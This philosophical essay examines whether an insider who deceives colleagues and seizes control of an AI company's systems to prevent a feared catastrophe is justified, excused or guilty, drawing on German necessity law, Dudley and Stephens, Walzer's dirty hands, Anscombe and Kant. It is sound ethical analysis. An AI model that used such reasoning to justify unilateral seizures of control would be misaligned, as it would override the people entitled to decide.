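German criminal law puts the two kinds of necessity in adjacent sections. Section 34, which the University of Nottingham's *Necessity* gives in English, covers what German lawyers call justifying necessity. People who act to avert an imminent danger to themselves or anyone else do not act unlawfully if the interest they protect substantially outweighs the one they harm. The danger can threaten property or honour as well as life. There must be no other way to avert it, and the act must be "an adequate means" of doing so.

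Section 35, in the University of Nottingham's *Duress*, is excusing necessity. It doesn't require the interest that the person protects to outweigh anything. The act remains unlawful, but the person "acts without guilt". In return, the conditions are much stricter:

| | Section 34 | Section 35 |
|---|---|---|
| What may be in danger | Any legal interest, including property | Life, limb or freedom |
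| Whose danger it may be | Anyone's | One's own, or that of a relative or someone close |
| Balance of harms | The protected interest must substantially outweigh the other | No such requirement |
| Effect | The act is lawful | The act is unlawful, but the person is not guilty |

The excuse also fails if we could expect the person to accept the danger, in particular because they caused it or had a special legal duty to face it. Courts may still reduce the sentence of someone who caused the danger, but not the sentence of someone who had a duty to face it.

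The restriction to relatives and friends reflects the usual view that someone who steps in for strangers has chosen freely, though saving a stranger seems at least as admirable as saving a cousin. An AI catastrophe that endangered everyone would make the restriction almost meaningless, because the insider's children would be in danger too and section 35 doesn't require that they alone benefit. A German court would probably start with section 34 anyway, because the seizure protects lives at the expense of property and company rules. If the judges decided that a private takeover could never be an adequate means, the insider could turn to section 35, but would then have to explain their part in building the system.

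### Shooting down a hijacked aircraft

Neither section helps a person who kills innocent strangers to save a larger number of other strangers. German lawyers generally refuse to weigh lives against each other under section 34, and section 35 covers only people close to the defendant. The German parliament tried to deal with one such case in advance, partly in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to an incident in January 2003, when an armed man in a light aircraft threatened to crash into the European Central Bank in Frankfurt. The Aviation Security Act of 2005 allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a hijacked plane, but only if it was clear that the hijackers meant to kill people with the plane and nothing else would stop them.

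Six people brought a complaint, arguing that they flew often and might one day be on such a plane. In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, the Federal Constitutional Court declared the power void, partly because the constitution did not let the federal government use military weapons in disaster relief. The court also held that the state must respect the right to life and human dignity of everyone on board, and may not treat innocent passengers as mere objects. The judges held that dignity does not depend on how long a person has left to live, so the state could not justify killing the passengers by saying they would probably die anyway. They did not think that shooting down a plane carrying only the attackers would violate these rights.

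The court left open how a criminal court should treat a minister who gave the order anyway. Many German scholars would acquit the minister on the basis of a "supra-legal" excuse, meaning one that no statute contains. The idea became important after the Second World War, in the trials of doctors who had helped select psychiatric patients for the Nazi killing programme and said they had done so to save the rest. Its supporters hold that such a person acts unlawfully, because the victims had a right not to die for others, but faces such a terrible conflict of conscience that we should not condemn the person's decision, whatever it is. Critics reply that judges should not invent a defence the legislature chose not to provide, particularly for killing.

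This excuse comes closest to the insider's situation. It doesn't require panic or a threat to the family, and it can apply to someone who has thought carefully and acts for the sake of others. But it deals with killing the innocent, whereas the seizure as described so far takes away only people's work and their control of a company. The insider would need this excuse if the seizure were also going to kill people.

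The defence minister Franz Josef Jung showed the weakness of the supra-legal excuse in 2007, when he said that he would order a plane shot down despite the ruling and appealed to a supra-legal emergency. An excuse is meant for someone caught unprepared by events. A minister who announces beforehand that he will rely on it turns it into a permission, which the court had just refused to give him.

### Convicting first and showing mercy afterwards

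English judges took a different course in *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884). The yacht *Mignonette* had sunk in the South Atlantic, leaving four men in an open boat with almost no food or water. After nearly three weeks the captain, Tom Dudley, killed the cabin boy, Richard Parker, who was very ill. The mate, Edwin Stephens, had agreed to it. They and the fourth man lived on the body until a ship picked them up a few days later. The jury found that the men would probably have died if they had not eaten the boy, and that he would probably have died before them.

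The judges convicted Dudley and Stephens of murder. Lord Coleridge pointed out that the person deciding whether such a killing was necessary would be the one who stood to gain from it. He also refused to treat the men's ordeal as an excuse, while admitting that he might have given in himself. "We are often compelled to set up standards we cannot reach ourselves", he said. He added that the Crown could show mercy if the law was too harsh. The court passed the compulsory death sentence, and the Crown commuted it to six months in prison.

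The judgment doesn't separate justification from excuse very carefully. Milhizer quotes a sentence in which the court considers whether the killing can be "justified by some well-recognised excuse" as an example of this confusion. Coleridge mainly wanted to keep the rule against killing free of exceptions, and he would have objected to one based on either justification or excuse.

Gardner agrees with Coleridge that people's weaknesses don't determine what we may expect of them. But if even a conscientious judge thinks he would have yielded, the standard arguably demands too much. Kadish, whom Dressler's treatise quotes, thinks that blaming someone who doesn't deserve it is "a kind of falsehood" and, if it hurts them, an injustice. If Dudley and Stephens had a good excuse, they should not have spent even six months in prison, and calling them murderers was unfair whatever the sentence.

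Convicting the insider and then showing mercy lets the law forbid every private seizure without savagely punishing the one person who turns out to have been right. But the officials who decide on mercy may be friends of the company, or may have ignored the insider's warnings. An insider who expects mercy is also taking a gamble, which Coleridge might have thought was a good thing.

### Whether the insider fits

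The insider's best excuse is fear. They believe that everyone they love will die if the release goes ahead, and it would be strange to say that a parent in that position should just go home. In another paper, Gardner says that people who plead emotional excuses are claiming that their emotions were reasonable and that they acted on them. Fear of a catastrophe is reasonable if the evidence for one is good. Reasonable mistakes about the evidence raise separate problems, but the insider in version A makes no mistake.

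The main difficulty is that the seizure is planned. The climber outside the cabin has minutes to decide, while the insider may have had weeks and must have thought about how to succeed. Someone with enough time to prepare a seizure usually also has enough time to look for a lawful alternative. The insider's planning is a stronger objection than their calmness. As the 2024 article suggests, a calm person may deserve an excuse as much as a frightened one, and long-lasting fear often makes people methodical.

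Claire Finkelstein discusses a planned killing in *Self-Defense as a Rational Excuse* (1996). Judy Norman shot her husband while he slept, after he had given her a prolonged beating and threatened to kill her. North Carolina courts denied her a plea of self-defence because the attack she feared was not imminent. Finkelstein thinks the law should have a category of "rational excuse" for people like Norman, who have no psychological impairment and act for a reason we can accept as exonerating, even though the law does not endorse what they did. She would restrict this excuse to people whose beliefs are reasonable.

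The insider is claiming more than Norman did, although they look like a good candidate for an excuse. Finkelstein regards self-defence as an excuse because the defender is protecting herself, and suggests that protecting others has a higher moral priority. An insider who took control to save humanity would therefore have a claim to be justified. To ask for an excuse instead, they would have to say that they did it for their own family, and that we should make allowances for their being unable to care about everyone equally. Few people who set out to save the world would want to say this, and in many cases it wouldn't be true.

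The 2024 article mentions an argument by Baron that it can be condescending to excuse someone who deserves a justification. Her example is a woman who kills her abuser because she has no other way out. Saying that fear distorted her judgment overlooks how bad her situation really was. The insider in version A could object to being excused for the same reason. An excuse suits the insider in version B better, because the danger they were responding to didn't exist.

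### Whether someone who would do it again can have an excuse

After the seizure, somebody is bound to ask the insider whether they would do it again, and the insider may well say yes. That answer doesn't necessarily rule out an excuse. Janice could admit that she would steal for the gangster again if he came back and threatened her son. She would be telling us how strong the pressure was, and she could still believe that the theft was wrong.

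The insider probably means instead that the seizure was right. A person who believes that can't sincerely offer an excuse, because an excuse admits the wrong. Other people can still offer one on their behalf. A court might conclude that the insider acted wrongly, that they are mistaken to go on defending the act, and that a decent person in their position could easily have thought the same. Lawyers also plead in the alternative, arguing that their client was right and, if not, doesn't deserve blame. This is coherent because the excuse depends on what the insider faced at the time, which a lack of remorse afterwards can't change.

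Counting on an excuse can undermine it. Gardner thinks it destroys the excuse, because the threat alone was not enough to move the person. The 2024 article is more lenient. On its view, someone who commits a crime to protect their children may be relieved that the law will not send them to prison, and this alone shouldn't disqualify them, provided it wasn't their only motive. On either view, an insider who worked out beforehand that a jury would sympathise, and would not have gone ahead otherwise, would struggle to claim the excuse.

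The insider's willingness to do it again is also a good reason to keep them away from such systems in future, so the company could dismiss someone it doesn't blame at all.

### Mercy, pardon and forgiveness

The 2024 article argues that an excuse can't be a favour that the blamer may withhold, because it reduces or removes the blame a person deserves. If the insider has a complete excuse and the court convicts them anyway, the court has made a mistake. Gardner says in a note that people with an excuse need no forgiveness or mercy. Someone who acted out of character and feels remorse may be a good candidate for both, but that is because they are to blame.

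Mercy means treating someone less harshly than they deserve. A judge can show it in sentencing, and the Crown showed it to Dudley and Stephens. A pardon is an official act that lifts some or all of the legal consequences of a crime. A government might pardon the insider out of mercy, because it thinks they were right, or because it wants their help with the next system, and we may not be able to tell which from the pardon itself.

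Forgiveness is up to the people the insider wronged. The colleagues can stop resenting what happened even if a court has convicted the insider, and they can go on resenting it after a pardon. Here the insider's attitude does matter, because it is hard to forgive someone who says they would deceive you again tomorrow. An insider who wants forgiveness but still believes the seizure was right is asking to be forgiven for something they don't consider a mistake. An excuse can't help with that request, which makes sense only if doing the right thing can still wrong somebody.

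## The view that the act is right and still a wrong: dirty hands

In his 1973 article *Political Action*, Walzer argues that an act of government can be exactly the right thing to do in utilitarian terms and still leave the person who does it guilty of a moral wrong. On this view, the insider can sensibly ask the colleagues to forgive something that the insider doesn't regret.

Walzer took the phrase "dirty hands" from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre in which a Communist leader, Hoerderer, says that his hands are dirty up to the elbows and asks whether anyone can govern innocently. Walzer answers that nobody can. His evidence is mostly how people judge politicians, along with plays and political writing. He thinks that if popular opinion resists utilitarianism, philosophers may be able to learn from that resistance as well as explain it.

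### The candidate and the ward boss

Walzer's first example is a decent candidate who ought to win his election. To win, he has to make a deal with a dishonest ward boss, a local party organiser who can deliver votes, and give the boss a say over school construction contracts for the next four years. The candidate puts off his aides whenever they mention the deal.

If the candidate is reluctant only because the thought of dealing with this particular man makes him feel unclean, Walzer doesn't find that very interesting. But the candidate may have better reasons. Some of his supporters back him because they believe he would never make such a deal. He may suspect that he is tempted for the sake of his career. He may fear that deals like this will stop him from achieving what he is running for. Or he may simply think that the deal is dishonest and therefore wrong.

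These scruples show that he is a good man, and his supporters hope that he will overcome them. Walzer stresses that they want him in particular to make the deal, because he knows that it is wrong. In *Seductions of Power*, Hall (2026) quotes a practical reason for this preference from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought that only politicians who recognise what is morally bad about such acts have much chance of avoiding them when they aren't necessary.

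The insider has similar reasons to hesitate. Their colleagues gave them access because they seemed trustworthy. The insider may not know whether they care more about the danger or about being the person who stops it. After one seizure, companies may be slower to listen to the next employee who says a system is dangerous.

### The order to torture

Because most of us are used to political deals, Walzer adds a harsher case, the one Nielsen was answering. A politician wins office during a long colonial war by promising peace, and he often and angrily condemns torture during the campaign. He goes to the colonial capital to negotiate and finds a terrorist campaign under way there. His officials ask him to authorise the torture of a captured rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, where the rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings that will go off within twenty-four hours. He gives the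 order, still believing that torture is always wrong.

Walzer asks whether it would be enough for the politician to feel very sad. St Augustine described a melancholy soldier who knew that his war was just and grieved over the killing. But Augustine did not think that killing in a just war was wrong, whereas the politician and many of the people who voted for him think that torture is. Those voters may therefore expect more from him than melancholy. He has committed "a moral crime", and his willingness to admit his guilt and bear it is the only evidence he can offer that he is good enough for politics but not too good for it. Walzer writes that "it is by his dirty hands that we know him", while someone who was only a politician would pretend that his hands were clean.

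The insider in version D will probably do that. But an insider who had read Walzer could fake guilt, so the colleagues can't rely on guilt to tell which version they are dealing with.

### Whether the guilt is real

Walzer considers several ways a utilitarian might say that these two politicians are innocent. One is to judge every decision only by its own circumstances, so that a politician who calculates carefully and in good faith can make a mistake, even a terrible one, but can't commit a crime. Walzer replies that people don't live like this. We share moral rules with others, come up against those rules, and have to explain ourselves when we break them.

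A utilitarian could treat moral rules as summaries of past experience that warn us not to act hastily. Breaking one for a good reason would then not be a wrong, and someone who did it after careful thought might be proud. Walzer answers that we rarely are proud, and that we defend ourselves as if the rule had an authority that didn't depend on its past usefulness.

Walzer doubts that people would keep feeling the guilt Hare approves of once they accepted Hare's explanation of it. A man convinced that he did nothing wrong, and that his guilt is only a helpful habit, no longer has a reason to feel guilty. So the more politicians accept the theory, the less it will restrain them. Walzer also points out that the theory encourages innocent people to suffer because their suffering is useful.

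He illustrates the difference with a firing squad in which some of the rifles contain blanks, so none of the men knows whether he has killed anyone. If the execution isn't wrong, the trick spares innocent men a painful feeling, and we should be glad when it works. But if one of the men believes the prisoner is innocent, takes part anyway for some overriding political reason, and is comforted by the blanks, he can't have held that belief very seriously.

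We can test the insider in a similar way by supposing they learn that an automatic check would have stopped the release a minute later anyway. An insider who merely hates conflict might be relieved that so little had depended on them. One who believes they betrayed their colleagues would still think they had something to answer for, and might feel worse.

This argument shows that people who feel guilty in the way Walzer describes also believe that they are guilty, but not that the belief is true. Hare and Nielsen could accept the psychology and say that the belief is false. Walzer would have to reply that we shouldn't dismiss so much of ordinary moral thought as a mistake merely because a theory can't account for it. How convincing that reply is depends on how far one trusts ordinary moral thought.

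In a footnote Walzer rejects another view, which he finds in the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, that the politician's anguish comes from not knowing how things will turn out. On this view, if the good result comes about, he was justified and can stop feeling guilty, and if it doesn't, he has committed a crime. Walzer says that success will relieve a good man who knows he did wrong, but gives him no reason to think he is cleared, because later events can't absolve him, though his victims might. The view would be even harder to apply to the insider, because if the catastrophe never happens, later observers will have very little to go on in judging the act.

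### Why neither defence is enough

Walzer thinks that people who break moral rules for good reasons often offer both an excuse and a justification, in Austin's sense of the words. His example is Hamlet, who tells his mother "I must be cruel only to be kind". "I must be cruel" is an excuse, because it admits a fault and pleads that he has no choice. "Only to be kind" justifies the cruelty by the kindness that will come of it. But the justification is incomplete, because Hamlet doesn't claim that he isn't really being cruel.

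An insider who relied on justification alone would tell the colleagues, "Given the danger, I didn't betray you." One who relied on an excuse would say, "I betrayed you out of fear, and I shouldn't have." Walzer's insider would say, "I betrayed you, and I ought to have done it." Walzer can allow this because he thinks a rule still stands when we override it, so we know that we have done something wrong even when it was the best thing to do.

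Other philosophers find this combination unstable. Coady remarks in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that it tends to collapse Austin's distinction between justification and excuse, since a justified act needs no excuse. He adds that Tamar Meisels, writing about terrorism and torture, keeps the idea of dirty hands but treats it only as an excuse. Her view is easier to understand, but it gives up Walzer's claim that the politician did what he ought to have done.

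The nearest idea in legal theory is Morawetz's category of "justified wrongs", which he proposed for defences that lawyers have trouble classifying, such as duress and reasonable mistake. The category lets them distinguish between conduct that is justified from society's point of view and conduct that is justified from the actor's. He suggests that someone under duress shows a morally acceptable preference for themselves or a third party over other people.

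Janice's theft to protect her son fits Morawetz's category well, and so does the seizure in version B. Walzer's politicians fit less well, because the candidate's supporters also want him to make the deal. He is justified from their point of view too, but he is still guilty. Walzer claims that an act can be both right and wrong for everyone, including the person who does it, while Morawetz's category explains how an act can look right to one person and wrong to everyone else.

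### Three ways of living with guilt

Walzer goes on to describe three ways of thinking about what a guilty politician is like, and finds something right in each.

Walzer takes the first from Machiavelli, who says that a ruler has to learn "how not to be good". A man who wants to found a republic may have to murder his brother, as Romulus did. If he succeeds, he wins glory, and the rest of us decide his crimes were worth it or, more likely, forget them. Walzer insists that Machiavelli never calls the crimes good, but complains that we never learn what this hero thinks of himself.

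The German sociologist Max Weber, in his lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, imagines a politician who knows exactly what he is doing. He accepts that violence is part of his work, gives up his soul in order to do good, and suffers for it ever after. Walzer admires the self-knowledge but distrusts the suffering, because the politician himself decides how much of it is enough. People who tell us how much they suffer in doing their duty are sometimes masochists or hypocrites. An insider who told colleagues about sleepless nights would be asking them to accept the suffering as atonement, though they couldn't measure it.

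In Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, Russian revolutionaries kill and are then willing to die for it, so that someone else decides their punishment. Walzer prefers this version, though he finds Camus extreme, because deciding what penalty fits the crime makes us think about how bad the crime was. The other two versions place hardly any limit on what a politician may do once he has accepted that he must do wrong.

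### Supreme emergency

The school contracts show that in 1973 Walzer did not require a disaster before politicians could rightly dirty their hands, and he says it is "often right" for them to do so. He set a far higher bar in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), where he used the idea without the name. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the book defends the British bombing of German cities early in the Second World War. Walzer held that deliberately killing thousands of civilians was gravely immoral, and that the threat of a Nazi victory was so terrible that the British had to do it. He called this situation a supreme emergency. He held that once the emergency had passed, the bombing was simply immoral, and so were the atomic attacks on Japan.

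In a later essay, *Emergency Ethics* (2004), he made the connection with dirty hands explicit. He wrote that leaders may not dirty their hands when the danger is "anything less than communal death". Neither of his original examples meets this condition. The bombs in the apartment buildings might kill hundreds of people, but the country would survive, and nobody's survival depends on the school contracts.

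Coady calls the change a dramatic shift in Walzer's view of when politicians may do wrong. In their survey of the debate, *50 Years of Dirty Hands* (2023), Nick and de Wijze agree that grubby deals with ward bosses fall far short of the new threshold, but they attribute the change to Walzer's turn to the subject of war. Because a leader's decisions in war can kill vast numbers of civilians, he demanded much more before a leader could break its rules. They add that he regards the underlying problem as the same in war and in peace. Their reading leaves room for a lower threshold when the wrong is smaller. Walzer's 2004 wording supports Coady's reading, since it makes no exception for peacetime.

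The difference could decide the insider's case. A catastrophe that threatened the whole human race would be serious enough on either reading, because Walzer says that the death of a community is the greatest loss we can imagine "except for the destruction of humanity itself". But if the system in version A would have killed ten thousand people in one city, then on Coady's reading the insider cannot claim to have acted rightly, even though they saved many more lives than the leader who ordered the torture and did nothing nearly as cruel. That seems too strict. It makes more sense for the required danger to depend on how bad the act is, so that deceiving colleagues and shutting them out requires a smaller emergency than bombing a city does. This helps the insider only if the seizure stays small. Someone who keeps control afterwards, or extends it, has done something much worse and needs a much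 stronger reason.

Walzer is also ambiguous about what must be in danger for there to be a supreme emergency. Sometimes he means people's lives and sometimes the continuing life of a community, its "ongoingness". Coady objects that these are very different. Communities have often coped, and sometimes flourished, after a conquest that changed how they lived, and he doubts that preventing such a change could justify slaughtering the innocent. The ambiguity would be dangerous with AI, since many people who don't expect it to kill anybody do expect it to transform work, politics and culture. If a threat to a way of life counts as a supreme emergency, a great many insiders could claim to be facing one.

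### The case that the problem belongs to public office

Everything so far concerns politicians, and the insider isn't one. In 1973 Walzer gave three reasons for thinking the problem arises most sharply in politics. Politicians claim to act for the rest of us but also gain power and glory for themselves. They rule over us. And they use or threaten violence against foreigners and against us.

Walzer also thought politicians had chosen their predicament. A candidate who refuses to get his hands dirty disappoints his supporters, who may fairly say that he should not have run. The rest of us probably have a right to avoid positions in which we might have to do terrible things, a right Walzer compares to the legal right not to incriminate oneself.

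By 2004 Walzer was putting more weight on the duties of the office. He wrote that no government may put its people's lives at risk while it could still reduce the danger, even by immoral means, because "that is what political leaders are for". Nick and de Wijze report that Walzer said in a recent interview that a politician who won't order torture, even when it would very probably save innocent people, keeps his hands clean but fails the citizens he is responsible for. Walzer returned to the 1973 article in *Dirty Hands Revisited* (2023), where he still presents dirty hands as a difficulty for politicians.

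Many other writers agree. Hall, who is critical of the theory, describes the usual argument for it. People in high office have to defend the country and provide public goods, so they must judge more by consequences than ordinary citizens do, and they should sometimes do things for which we would condemn a private person outright. On this view, the engineer who takes control of a dangerous system has broken the rules that bind everybody, without the responsibility that gives a politician a reason to break them.

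Walzer himself was uneasy about giving political communities special status. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, as Coady quotes it, he says individuals may not attack innocent people even to save their own lives, but communities in an emergency seem to have larger prerogatives. He admits he can't fully explain the difference without giving communal life a kind of transcendence he doesn't believe it has.

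It is also unclear whether an election gives anyone permission to do wrong. David Archard and others argue that democratic citizens authorise their leaders' dirty acts and so share the guilt. Coady replies that hiring a debt collector doesn't entitle him to torture the debtor, even if nothing else will make the debtor pay. The politician in the torture case had campaigned against torture, so it would be strange to say the voters authorised him to order it.

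Still, the election makes him responsible for the people in those apartment buildings and gives them a way to remove him from office.

### The case that anyone can face it

Walzer conceded in 1973 that we can get dirty hands in private life and sometimes should, but he didn't pursue the idea. Zaibert (2023), in *The Non-Political Foundations of the Problem of Dirty Hands*, thinks he should have. Walzer first states the problem as whether a person ever has to choose between two wrong courses of action, a question that isn't specific to politics. Zaibert argues that nobody can lead a recognisably human life without getting their hands dirty.

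He rejects the reasons for singling out politicians. People outside politics can also act on behalf of others, enjoy power too much, and be dangerous. Politicians may face such choices more often, and with more at stake, but he thinks this doesn't help explain what the problem is.

He also denies that private people have a right to avoid terrible choices. If you have no good reason to enter a situation where you will have to do something terrible, you have something more like a duty to stay out of it. If doing the terrible thing is the only way to prevent something much worse, you have something more like a duty to do it. Neither choice is up to you in the way that growing a beard is. The comparison with the right not to incriminate oneself also fails, because that right protects individuals against a powerful state, and the person we could save is not one.

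Zaibert's historical example is Chaim Rumkowski and Adam Czerniakow, who headed the Jewish administrations of the ghettos in Łódź and Warsaw under Nazi control. When the Nazis ordered Czerniakow to help deport children to their deaths, he killed himself. Rumkowski co-operated with deportations and ruled his ghetto harshly because he believed that this would save as many Jews as possible. The Łódź ghetto was the last one the Nazis destroyed, and if the war had ended a few months earlier, he might have been credited with saving thousands. Zaibert refuses to say which man acted less badly. He doesn't think either was a politician, since both were prisoners appointed by the Nazis, but he thinks both plainly faced the problem of dirty hands.

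Other writers have also applied the idea outside government, and Nick and de Wijze mention work on lawyers, doctors, police officers and business leaders. They also describe an argument by Patrick Taylor Smith about revolutionaries, who seize power unilaterally and disrupt valuable relationships, hoping to replace them with something better. The insider resembles these people more closely than any minister, although the insider may only want to stop something. Nick and de Wijze expect AI to produce dirty-hands problems, but the ones they raise concern machines that make such decisions by themselves.

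Even Walzer's own examples include people without a political mandate, such as Romulus and Camus's assassins, who were trying to bring down the government. His later treatment of people without a state is less consistent. Coady notes that Walzer dismissed as a pretence terrorists' claims that they had no alternative, but was not similarly suspicious of governments that bombed cities. In 2004 Walzer allowed that terrorism might be justified against a genocide. Two years later he said that a hypothetical Jewish terrorist campaign against German civilians in the 1940s might have been excusable, though not justifiable, if it had been likely to stop the murder of the Jews.

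That last judgment suggests that Walzer is more inclined to excuse a private person who does a terrible thing for the best of reasons than to say that they did right by doing wrong. But terrorism kills innocent people, whereas the insider in version A might only have to lie to some and lock them out.

### The insider without a mandate

Suppose a minister learns what the insider knows in version A. She has no legal power to stop the release, but she orders the police to take over the company's systems anyway. The staff lose as much as they would have from the insider's seizure, and the catastrophe doesn't happen. Walzer's account fits her almost exactly. She has broken the law and wronged the staff to protect people whose safety is her responsibility, and she should admit it.

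The insider has done the same thing to the same people as the minister. But the minister misuses power that the public gave her and that parliament or the voters can take away, whereas the insider seizes power that nobody gave them and that may be hard for anyone to take back. If a politician's mandate is part of what makes the dirty act right, then the insider's seizure is wrong and not also right, and the insider could ask only for an excuse.

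The difficulty with this is that in version A everyone will die unless an engineer takes control, and it is very hard to believe that she ought to let them die because nobody elected her. Zaibert's argument is stronger here, but a defender of Walzer could accept it and still hold that offices matter, since the mandate could affect how much wrong there is in the act. On that view, the insider in version A does the right thing but is guiltier than the minister, because she has betrayed her colleagues and also made a decision that belonged to the public.

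Some insiders might have a limited mandate. An executive with authority over releases can refuse to approve one and has no need to seize anything. A safety researcher may have a duty to look for dangers and report them, but the company can hardly have meant that role to include taking over the company.

Coady says that in an emergency, the special duties of a role normally give way to more general moral duties. A client told a counsellor at the University of California that he planned to kill a young woman named Tarasoff. The counsellor broke confidentiality to tell the police, but the client killed her, and a court later held that the counsellor should have warned her or her family as well. By the same reasoning, an insider who knows of a deadly danger may break a promise of secrecy. This helps the insider only up to a point, because the court required a warning and didn't suggest that the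 counsellor should have locked the client up himself.

Perhaps a person without an office could have dirty hands in theory, but nobody should act on the theory in practice. Hall comes close to this view about politicians. He accepts that we can imagine cases in which terrible things will happen unless someone violates another person's rights, but he thinks a responsible politician knows how often leaders have falsely claimed necessity. He quotes the political theorist Judith Shklar, who thought that much of what rulers have called necessity was "merely princely wilfulness". He adds that holding power leads people to the flattering belief that history depends on them, and that public institutions exist partly to protect us from individuals' bad judgment. A politician who kept this in mind would strongly resist any adviser who said that this time the violation really was necessary.

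These warnings apply more strongly to the insider, who may have no advisers and probably has to plan in secret. Hall also doubts that citizens can judge dirty hands afterwards, because governments rarely let them see enough of the evidence. After a seizure, the insider would control the systems that hold much of the evidence.

Hall calls the theory of dirty hands seductive because it presents the wrongdoer as someone who nobly ruins himself for everyone else. Walzer hoped that guilt would make people slow to do wrong, and in a good politician it might. But an insider could be attracted to the role of guilty saviour, and would then have good reason to distrust their own belief that the seizure is necessary.

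## The view that the act stays wrong and the agent stays guilty

Someone can agree with Walzer that the insider is guilty but deny that they did the right thing. On this view the seizure was wrong however well it turned out, and the insider has no excuse, because they acted deliberately and had time to think. The view is hard to accept in version A, where it seems to imply that a person who could save everyone should stand aside. Some defenders believe that certain acts are wrong whatever the stakes. Others believe that people in the insider's position can't trust their own judgment that their case is an exception.

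### Acts we must never do

In 1956 Oxford University gave an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who as US President had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Elizabeth Anscombe, a Catholic philosopher who taught there, was one of the few people to oppose the degree. In *Mr. Truman's Degree*, she pointed out that when Truman gave the order, he knew Japan had twice tried to negotiate a peace. His defenders said the bombs had saved a great many lives by ending the war sooner, but she thought that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to an end is murder, whatever the end.

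Two years later Anscombe wrote an article that Coady's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes as an early contemporary defence of absolutism, the view that some acts are forbidden whatever the consequences. She complained that the best-known English moral philosophers since the late nineteenth century had all allowed that a good enough result could make it right to kill an innocent person. Her list of forbidden acts included killing the innocent, punishing one person for another's crime, and treachery, by which she meant winning someone's trust in a grave matter and then betraying them to their enemies. She thought the point of a strict prohibition was to keep people from being tempted by fear or hope of the consequences.

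Anscombe also held the unusual view that people are responsible for the bad results of their bad actions but get no credit for the good results, and are not responsible for the bad results of acting well. So an insider who killed innocent people to stop the release would be responsible for those deaths and get no credit for saving humanity, but an insider who refused to kill would not be responsible for the catastrophe.

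Her view leaves little room for an excuse based on fear. *Are There Any Intrinsically Unjust Acts?* quotes her description of a just man as one who habitually refuses to take part in unjust actions "for fear of any consequences", or to gain any advantage for himself or anyone else. But she wrote "habitually", so an absolutist could still think that a just person who gave in once, under terrible pressure, deserved less blame.

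The obvious objection to absolutism is that everyone dies if the agent refuses to do wrong. Walzer, whom Coady quotes, thinks that in a real disaster absolutism amounts to "a refusal to think about what it means for the heavens to fall". Coady reports several replies. Absolutists think only a few acts are absolutely forbidden, so they still care about consequences in most of life. They can dismiss as fantasy some of the disasters that philosophers imagine. Their opponents also have absolute rules, since a utilitarian allows no exceptions to the rule that we should do whatever has the best results. Coady thinks we can reasonably be more confident that murder is always wrong than that we should always maximise happiness.

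These answers show that absolutism isn't foolish, but I doubt they would persuade many people who had to apply it in version A. Coady also mentions Hanna Levy-Haas, who kept a diary in the Belsen concentration camp and survived. A fellow prisoner argued that morality no longer applied in the camp because survival came first. Levy-Haas rejected this because it would have meant betraying her principles to save herself. She is easy to admire, but she was deciding what she would do to stay alive. The insider would be keeping their principles and letting everyone else die, and most of those people have had no say in it.

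However, the insider may not have to break any of Anscombe's absolute rules. *Are There Any Intrinsically Unjust Acts?* contrasts two cases. Having a court execute an innocent person is always unjust. But depriving people of their property without going through the courts is not always unjust, since you might need to set off an explosion that destroys someone's machine in order to divert a flood or stop a fire from spreading. The insider in version A does much the same by taking over a company's systems to prevent a far worse disaster. Deceiving the colleagues is harder to defend, but it falls short of treachery in her sense, because the insider doesn't hand them over to an enemy. Stricter absolutists would object to the lies. Coady names Augustine, Aquinas and Kant as philosophers who thought lying is always wrong.

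Absolutism is therefore a strong objection to a seizure that kills innocent people, but a weak one to a seizure that only shuts them out. If the seizure kills, the reply that everyone would otherwise have died applies only in versions A and D, because in versions B and C the deaths prevented nothing. In version D, the reply defends only the act, because the person wanted power.

### Kant and the plank

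Immanuel Kant discussed a shipwrecked man who saves himself by pushing someone else off a plank that can hold only one of them. Earlier writers on natural law had argued that people in such emergencies have a right of necessity to kill. *Kant and the Supposed Right of Necessity* (2026) examines Kant's rejection of that right and his "curious argument" that the killer, though guilty, should go unpunished. Messner (2024), in *Tracing the Permission to Act in Necessity in the Germanic Tradition*, quotes Kant as saying that no necessity could "make what is wrong conform with law".

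Kant's reason for not punishing the man who pushes another off the plank to save himself is that no legal threat could deter him. The worst penalty the law can threaten is a later death, which he may avoid by escaping or being acquitted, but he will certainly drown if he lets go of the plank. Kant concluded that the man is culpable but that the court can't usefully punish him, and he complained that lawyers had mistaken this for a finding that the act was lawful.

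The same reasoning applies to an insider who is sure that the release will kill everyone. Suppose the law threatens them with life in prison. If they do nothing, they expect to die before they could have served much of the sentence. If the seizure succeeds, they may go to prison, but they and their family will be alive. A harsher penalty makes no difference, because even a death sentence would only replace a death they consider certain with one that might not happen.

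The argument does depend on the insider being nearly certain. In the earlier worked example, the seizure would improve the insider's own chance of survival by only one in a thousand. Few people would accept twenty years in prison for that, so the threat of prison could deter someone thinking only of their own survival. Someone concerned for billions of other people might go ahead anyway, but Kant's argument doesn't cover them, because it is about a man trying to save his own life.

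Another difference is that the man in the water has no time to reconsider, while the insider may have weeks. The threat of a heavy penalty might lead the insider to recheck the evidence before becoming certain. If the law exempted people who were certain from punishment, it would protect the careless insider in version C as fully as the careful one in version A, and perhaps more often, since careless people become certain more easily.

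The best reply to Kant is that this is an argument about punishment and shows nothing about right and wrong. A threat would also fail to deter someone who was doing the right thing. Someone who thinks the seizure was justified can therefore accept everything Kant says about threats. (Courts may have reasons to punish that have nothing to do with deterrence, but they raise a separate question.)

Kant needs another reason for calling the act wrong, and in the plank case he has one, because the other man was doing nothing to harm the one who pushed him. But in version A the staff are about to release something that will kill everyone, so the insider who stops them resembles someone stopping an attacker, even if the staff don't know of the danger. In versions B and C the staff threaten nobody, so they are more like the man on the plank, although they lose much less than he does.

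Kant also condemned private seizures of power because he thought people owe the state almost complete obedience. *Legal Obligation, Criminal Wrongdoing, and Necessity* quotes him calling obedience to legislative authority "rightfully unconditional". He allowed people to refuse to do something immoral, so an insider could stop working on the system and resign, but he would have condemned taking control, even in version A.

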